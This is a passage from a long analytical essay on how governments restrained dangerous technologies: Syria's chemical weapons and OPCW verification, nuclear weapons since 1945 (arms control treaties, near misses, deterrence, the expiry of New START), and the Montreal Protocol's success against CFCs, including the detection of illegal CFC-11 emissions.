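In 2013 an attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. Syria joined the Convention that year to avert American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed them. The OPCW later found that the Syrian air force had used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin after Syria joined. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* recounts that in 2021 the member states took away Syria's voting rights, a step they had never taken before.

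Inspectors had noticed inconsistencies in the declaration, which the OPCW still judged inaccurate and incomplete in 2023. But they could not search the country without permission from Bashar al-Assad's government, which Russia protected in the UN Security Council. The hidden weapons began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more exist, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The new government added a production facility and two storage sites to the declaration in June, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November, inspectors identified what was probably more production or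 delivery equipment, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA.

The operation under the Convention removed most of the chemical stockpile Assad admitted to having, and without it he would have had far more sarin to use. The Convention's inspectors are good at confirming that a willing government has disarmed. If a government is unwilling, they can establish that something is missing, but other governments have to decide whether to act.

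Individuals have seldom been punished for using gas. Japan's gas warfare came up briefly at the Tokyo war crimes trials, but the court held nobody responsible for it. In October 2026, Syria's foreign minister said that 18 suspects in the Assad-era attacks, including senior officers, were in custody and facing a special court (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

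## Nuclear weapons since 1945

Governments agreed to ban poison gas before anyone could use it effectively, and armies used it anyway. No treaty mentioned nuclear weapons when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Arsenals grew for another forty years, and most of the rules restricting them came late.

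### How capability grew

At first only a rich state could build a nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, cost about $2 billion, most of it for factories to enrich uranium and make plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and Britain, France and China followed between 1952 and 1964.

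A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel. The first American test of one, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The largest nuclear explosion ever, a Soviet test on 30 October 1961, was equivalent to 50 million tonnes of TNT, or more than 3,000 Hiroshima bombs. Warheads later became less powerful, because an accurate missile can destroy the same target with a smaller one.

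The number of warheads kept rising until 1986, when the world had about 70,000. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026. Military forces had about 9,745 of these available, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. The total is 83 per cent below the peak, but the worst case has improved by much less, because a few hundred warheads could destroy the main cities of any country.

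The number of capable actors has grown most slowly. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and several other countries abandoned their programmes. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to prevent the spread, so the number may be lower partly because people heeded his warning. Physical constraints also limited the spread, since making bomb fuel takes large plants that are difficult to hide.

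### Why the United States built the bomb and used it

The Americans began work on the bomb in earnest because they feared that Germany would build one first. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) names this fear as the scientists' main motive. Seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory sent the report to the government in June 1945, a month after Germany's surrender. Allied intelligence officers had found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project at that point, but almost everyone else stayed.

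By then there were other reasons to continue. The factories were about to deliver, and Franck and colleagues expected people to argue that Congress and taxpayers deserved a return on their money. Japan had not accepted unconditional surrender, the fighting on Iwo Jima and Okinawa had killed many Americans, and planners were preparing an invasion.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union also mattered. President Harry Truman's war secretary, Henry Stimson, chaired the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who advised on the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the committee wanted to keep American nuclear superiority in case relations deteriorated, and Truman and Stimson thought they might later trade technical information for Soviet concessions. Historians still dispute how much this influenced the bombing. The wish to end the war quickly would probably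 have led to it anyway, because very few senior officials saw a strong reason to hold back. The German threat had first created the pressure to deploy the bomb, and that pressure continued after the threat ended.

### The scientists who objected

The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its nuclear monopoly for more than a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. It predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

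They were much less accurate about the bombs themselves. They thought a weapon equal to 20,000 tonnes of TNT might exist in ten years, but the first bomb tested, five weeks later, was that powerful. Within those ten years the United States had tested one about 750 times as powerful.

They thought a larger American stockpile would not bring safety, because an outnumbered enemy might be tempted to strike first. Without an agreement, the only protection they could see was to scatter the country's cities and industries, which they knew would be hard.

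They opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an agreement was possible. If it was, bombing a city without warning would destroy the trust it needed. If it wasn't, the attack would start the arms race early, when the United States would do better to delay the race and extend its lead. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan later, with international and public approval, perhaps after an ultimatum.

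The Interim Committee had already rejected a demonstration on 31 May. Its members feared that the bomb might fail, that Japan might move American prisoners into the target area or shoot down the aircraft, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon. Four scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, then reconsidered the question and wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work beforehand. In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

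The objectors did not know how much Soviet spies had already reported. Stalin had started a bomb programme during the war, so American silence would have delayed the race less than they hoped, though he made the programme a top priority only after Hiroshima. Franck and colleagues also doubted that the American public would support using the bomb, because polls had found most Americans against using poison gas. But in a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent approved of using the bomb.

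### Rules that took decades

Franck and colleagues had written that "no paper agreement can be sufficient," and the first American proposal included means of enforcement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. Inspectors would look for secret plants, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

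The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to reverse the steps, so that governments would destroy their bombs first and agree on controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking that anyone else had. Neither government trusted the other enough to accept the risk, but mistrust may not have been the only obstacle. Stalin probably wanted a bomb on any terms, and the United States tested two more that July during the talks. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

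The table shows how long the main treaties took, counting from the Franck Report. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had already warned Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill of an arms race, so counting from his warning would add about a year.

| Treaty | In force from | Lag | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 18 years | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 25 years | In force |
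| SALT I, a freeze on missile launchers | October 1972 | 27 years | Expired |
| INF Treaty, a ban on medium-range missiles | June 1988 | 43 years | Ended in 2019 |
| START I, cuts in long-range weapons | December 1994 | 49 years | Expired |
| New START, lower limits | February 2011 | 66 years | Expired |

The test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which governments could detect with their own instruments, but not underground tests, which were harder to verify. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that bans the use of nuclear weapons outright, so the lag in restraining their use is 81 years so far.

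Some safeguards came much faster, probably because they did not require anyone to give up a weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode an important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. By the end of August 1963, a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", was running between the two capitals. Members of Congress who visited NATO bases in 1960 found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by little more than a single American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

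### Three near misses

On the night of 23–24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Three of the eight crew died. The breakup released one bomb much as a crew would in a deliberate attack. Its parachute opened and it went through most of its arming sequence, but a switch the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not explode.

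The other bomb fell without a working parachute and buried itself in a field. The recovery team found its switch pointing to "armed", although later examination suggested that the impact had turned the dial without closing the circuit. The bomb had also not completed other steps needed to detonate.

Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the bombs' engineering, reviewed the accident in 1969. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe, and he thought a short circuit during the break-up could have armed a bomb. Other engineers consider that unlikely and point out that the switch worked. They agree with him on most of the facts, but nobody can now measure how likely the short circuit was.

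On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow about the signalling procedure, but the submarine's officers apparently never received the message. The air on board was hot and foul, and the crew had been out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, and the political officer calmed Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced.

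Orlov told this story about forty years later, and the commander of another submarine in the group doubted it. In Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and Savitsky could easily have believed he was under attack. There is little evidence that three officers had to agree to a launch, as they do in popular versions where Arkhipov alone refused. How close Savitsky came to firing is uncertain, although the torpedo and the misunderstanding are well established.

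On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were tense, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

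Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have retaliated on a satellite warning alone, because their procedures called for confirmation by radar. If Podvig is right, there were other safeguards after Petrov. But Petrov's superiors would have had only minutes to decide, and a report from him that the attack was real would have made their decision harder.

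These incidents were stopped because a switch worked, a captain calmed down and an officer distrusted his screen, and no treaty played a part. Engineers could design better switches, and did after the 1960s, but nobody had planned for Arkhipov to be on B-59 rather than on one of the other three submarines in his group.

### Deterrence, taboo and luck

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, meaning that leaders hold back because they expect retaliation. This fits the behaviour of the United States and the Soviet Union, which fought each other's allies for decades but avoided open war with each other. Deterrence explains less well why they also held back against countries that could not retaliate in kind. Armies had been much readier to use poison gas against such opponents. Yet the United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, without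 using a nuclear weapon. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the British Falkland Islands in 1982 and evidently did not expect Britain to retaliate with them.

Some of these cases have practical explanations. Guerrillas offer few good targets, and in Korea American leaders worried that the Soviet Union might retaliate elsewhere. But the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders also came to regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable in a way that ordinary bombs were not. Her best evidence comes from people who resented this taboo. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that they would somehow have to destroy it, which suggests that it was affecting policy.

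Survey experiments suggest that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is weak. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether to use a nuclear or conventional strike to destroy a terrorist laboratory that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied the chances of success. When both strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. In a later experiment, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 Americans. A majority preferred to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians, and nearly half still preferred it when the bomb would kill two million.

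Respondents in such surveys risk nothing and don't have to face allies or order the attack. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what a president would do, and Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders. But the results make it doubtful that voters would stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. If people abandon the taboo when a weapon becomes more useful, it is closer to a strong preference than to a prohibition.

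Luck can be part of the explanation even if both deterrence and the taboo are real. Deterrence works on leaders who understand their situation, but it can't prevent a short circuit or restrain a captain who mistakenly believes war has already started. Fear of a surprise attack may even make accidents more dangerous, since it gives each side a reason to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, later credited luck with preventing nuclear war. Critics reply that close calls also show safeguards working. The Goldsboro switch is a fair example of this, though Arkhipov's presence on B-59 fits McNamara's view better.

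### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to settle the argument. If the chance of nuclear use each year is a constant p, the chance of 81 years without any is (1 − p)⁸¹. That falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent, so a higher average risk is hard to reconcile with the record. This limit is loose, because a risk of 3.6 per cent a year would make nuclear use about 97 per cent likely within a century.

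Lower risks are difficult to tell apart. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 92 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Over the next century, however, an annual risk of 1 per cent implies a 63 per cent chance of nuclear use, while 0.1 per cent implies about 10 per cent. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the annual risk of a Cuba-like crisis leading to a world war at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent, and the record is compatible with that whole range.

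The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, though the risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in most years since. It puts an upper limit on the average risk over the period and could miss a recent increase. Near misses would help in estimating the risk if anyone knew how likely each was to end in a nuclear explosion. If each of the three described here had a one in ten chance of doing so, the chance that none would was still 73 per cent.

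### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both governments said they would still observe the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

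President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year while the two sides worked out a new agreement, but President Donald Trump turned him down. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, who defended the American position by calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China. These are real defects, but Trump could have kept the old limits for another year and still sought a broader treaty.

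The day after the expiry, the Kremlin reported that both sides wanted talks as soon as possible. Negotiations had still not begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated a 1985 declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin acknowledged nobody would have to comply.

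China has long refused three-way reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In a small change, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two countries make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Stockpiles have begun to grow again, though slowly so far. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China went from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and that it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The world total fell by about 50 that year, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130. Part of that rise reflects a new estimate of Russian forces rather than new weapons. This distinction will become harder to draw because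 Kristensen and Korda can no longer rely on the official figures that Russia and the United States exchanged under New START.

The restraint on testing has also weakened. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that a different department tests the warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. According to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Noticias Latam, Russia says it still observes its own moratorium but would respond if the United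 States tested.

The United States accuses China of testing in secret. A country can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock waves that distant instruments detect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives meant to make such tests easier to detect. Countries have mostly refrained from testing this century, and only North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear explosion. But suspicion alone could end this restraint, because each government has said or implied that it will match the others.

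Diplomats also failed to agree on a final document at the NPT's five-yearly review in May 2026. It was the third failure in a row, and the last agreed document dates from 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames a deadlock over Iran. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The NPT remains in force, and almost every country still belongs to it.

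Restraint is therefore weakening while the weapons remain, mainly through the loss of negotiated limits and verification. These let each side know roughly what the other had, though they never directly stopped a launch. Without that information, planners tend to assume the worst and ask for more weapons. Fear of retaliation, the locks on the weapons and the long habit of non-use still seem to be in place, though nobody can measure how strong they are. Nazaretyan expects societies to learn restraint from crises, and the hotline and the test ban fit that pattern, since both came within a year of the Cuban crisis. His theory explains less well why a society would later give up some of what it learned when the weapons that made the lesson necessary have not changed.

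Some Cold War arrangements survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* lists Russian and American centres that exchange messages around the clock, and agreements to give notice of missile launches. China notified the United States before test-firing long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although no agreement required it to. The paper also discusses a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China, the same number as in the former New START limit. China could probably accept this, since it would be unlikely to exceed 700 even with a missile in every launcher. The three governments would still have to agree on how to verify compliance.

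## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Governments took less than fifteen years to get from the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to a binding treaty against them, whereas nuclear arms control is weakening after decades of negotiation. CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that once cooled most refrigerators and propelled deodorant out of spray cans. They also destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more of that light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The treaty worked, and this is the clearest case of institutions catching up with a globally harmful technology in time.

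### A gas that passed its tests

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 the General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues made a replacement, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), that did not burn and was barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for electronics. World production of the two main ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, grew from about 40,000 tonnes in 1950 to about 800,000 in 1974.

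The safety tests were sound, but they covered only the gas's effects on people and buildings, and nobody asked where it went afterwards. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they accumulate there for decades. The British chemist James Lovelock first measured CFC-11 across the Atlantic in 1971–72, using a very sensitive detector he had invented. His 1973 paper stated that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

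*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) lists CFCs among well-meant inventions whose critics got little attention because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to contest. That describes the years after 1974 quite well. But for the first 44 years CFCs had no critics. Scientists had neither the measurements nor the chemistry to suspect a problem, so even a stricter regulator in 1930 would almost certainly have approved them.

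### How chlorine destroys ozone

Air currents slowly carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light is strong enough there to break the molecules apart, which frees chlorine atoms. An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms (O₃), and a chlorine atom (Cl) takes one of them:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a loose oxygen atom:

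ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is free again and can react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, so a relatively small amount of gas can destroy a large amount of ozone.

Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is usually held in compounds that don't destroy ozone. But in the Antarctic winter, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn these compounds into chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. This creates the ozone hole, a region of very thin ozone that forms every year and closes when the vortex breaks up.

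### From the warning to the treaty

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper arguing that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere and deplete ozone. They based their argument on laboratory chemistry and Lovelock's measurements, but nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

American shoppers began to avoid spray cans almost at once. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans around the same time. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up because a pump or a cheap hydrocarbon gas could do the same job. But most of Europe did much less, and growing sales of CFCs for refrigeration, foam and solvents offset much of the reduction.

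The manufacturers resisted further rules. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard, but it argued for years that the evidence fell short. This argument had some scientific support, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to only 2–4 per cent in 1984.

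The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because they all left out the reactions on polar clouds.

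On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their CFC production and use and then halve them within about ten years. Scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that because of this, the hole had played no part in the talks. It probably had some influence on the governments that sent the negotiators, but they accepted binding cuts two weeks before an aircraft expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

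The Protocol came into force on 1 January 1989, 14 and a half years after Molina and Rowland's paper, compared with a lag of 82 years for poison gas. This was only three years and seven months after the report of the hole. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period, so their first binding limit began in July 1999, 25 years after the paper.

### Why the agreement held

Hundreds of millions of people used CFCs, but about two dozen companies made most of the world's supply. Governments could therefore restrict CFCs by regulating those companies instead of monitoring every user.

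The companies could also expect to sell the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it acknowledged that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its main replacements were more expensive and would have struggled to compete with CFCs until the law removed CFCs from the market.

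Governments also had strong reasons to restrict CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. These estimates depend on how officials value a life and the distant future, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that far less favourable assumptions would have supported the same decision.

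Other countries might have stayed out and attracted the CFC industry. The Protocol discouraged this by requiring members to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country that exported refrigerators risked losing its best customers if it refused to join. The economist Scott Barrett considers this threat decisive because it made joining more attractive as membership grew.

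Trade limits alone would have been unfair to poor countries, which had caused little of the damage and needed cheap refrigeration. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund helps persuade countries to comply as well as join, since a government that misses a target risks losing funding.

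The parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list without a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, and the decision binds everyone. Adding a new chemical is slower, because each country must ratify the amendment. Some legal scholars complain that statutes become obsolete as soon as knowledge advances, and the procedure for speeding up cuts is one of the best models for avoiding that. The original rule only halved CFC use in industrial countries. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

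The Montreal Protocol could work without perfect compliance. Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production after the Soviet economy collapsed, and other governments paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

### What the treaty achieved

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated what this prevented by simulating a "world avoided" in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and people in the middle latitudes could get sunburnt in about five minutes. CFCs also trap heat, and IISD, a research institute, reports an estimate that the Protocol's original measures will avert up to 1 °C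 of warming by 2050.

These simulations probably exaggerate the treaty's effect, because even without it, governments were unlikely to let the ozone disappear for 80 years without acting. But CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and CFC-12 for about 100, so if governments had waited for severe damage before acting, the damage would have lasted for generations.

The same persistence makes recovery slow. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The bulletin cites the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, which projected recovery by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)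 reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the difference to an unusually powerful polar vortex and adds that the 2026 hole would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 peak.

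One cause of the delay is a treaty exemption that lets factories make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from feedstock emissions and space debris at up to a decade. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

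### The illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on declarations. But CFCs eventually escape into the atmosphere, where anyone can sample them, so scientists can check the reports without entering a factory.

The atmosphere held roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the 2010s, and sunlight destroys about a fiftieth of that, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. Some emissions are expected because old foam and refrigerators leak, but these emissions should decline as the equipment wears out.

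In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Measurements in Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, named 18 Chinese companies that it said were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

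In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They ran weather models backwards from spikes recorded at stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where pollution arrives when the wind blows from China. China disputed the scale of the problem, but its inspectors raided foam makers and closed illegal plants. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and a companion paper reported that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

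This was a success for verification, because outsiders detected the cheating, traced much of it and then confirmed that it had stopped. But the violation went on for about five years before anyone announced it, and the success depended partly on luck, since two good stations happened to be downwind. Scientists could not locate the rest of the increase because large parts of the world have no suitable stations.

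Monitoring remains weak. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, governments discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. They responded to another unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions, this time of the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23, by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

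### How far the case carries over

CFCs were replaceable because people wanted what the chemicals did, such as keeping food cold, and didn't care which gas did it. Once another gas could do the job at a tolerable price, most of the pressure to keep using CFCs disappeared. A safer substitute for a weapon is much harder to find, because the buyer wants the ability to destroy, and any substitute that provides it equally well is just as dangerous.

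DuPont's research into substitutes slowed when regulation looked unlikely and revived when it looked likely. Regulation therefore helped to produce the alternatives that made the rules easier to comply with, which suggests that governments should not wait for substitutes before making rules. Risk analysts use the term "differential technology development" for the deliberate effort to develop safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

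Substitutes can bring new dangers. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, committing countries to cut HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The EIA estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need at least $1.23 billion for 2027–2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half of the new sum is money left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the sum adequate, but a smaller fund gives countries less reason to comply.

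The rewards for cheating were also small. The Chinese foam makers saved some money, but no country gained a military advantage that would have forced its neighbours to cheat in response. A few years of illegal production delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, and there was time to detect and stop it. By contrast, monitoring the air over Hawaii would not reveal a secret stock of nerve agent, and its owner may need to use it only once.

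The case only partly supports Nazaretyan's theory. A shock helped bring about stronger restraint, as the theory predicts. But Nazaretyan also held that giving up a technology works only locally and temporarily, and nearly the whole world has given up CFCs. A defender could rightly say that people kept refrigeration and only changed the gas, but this also shows that a society can make a technology less dangerous without becoming wiser or more restrained in its habits.

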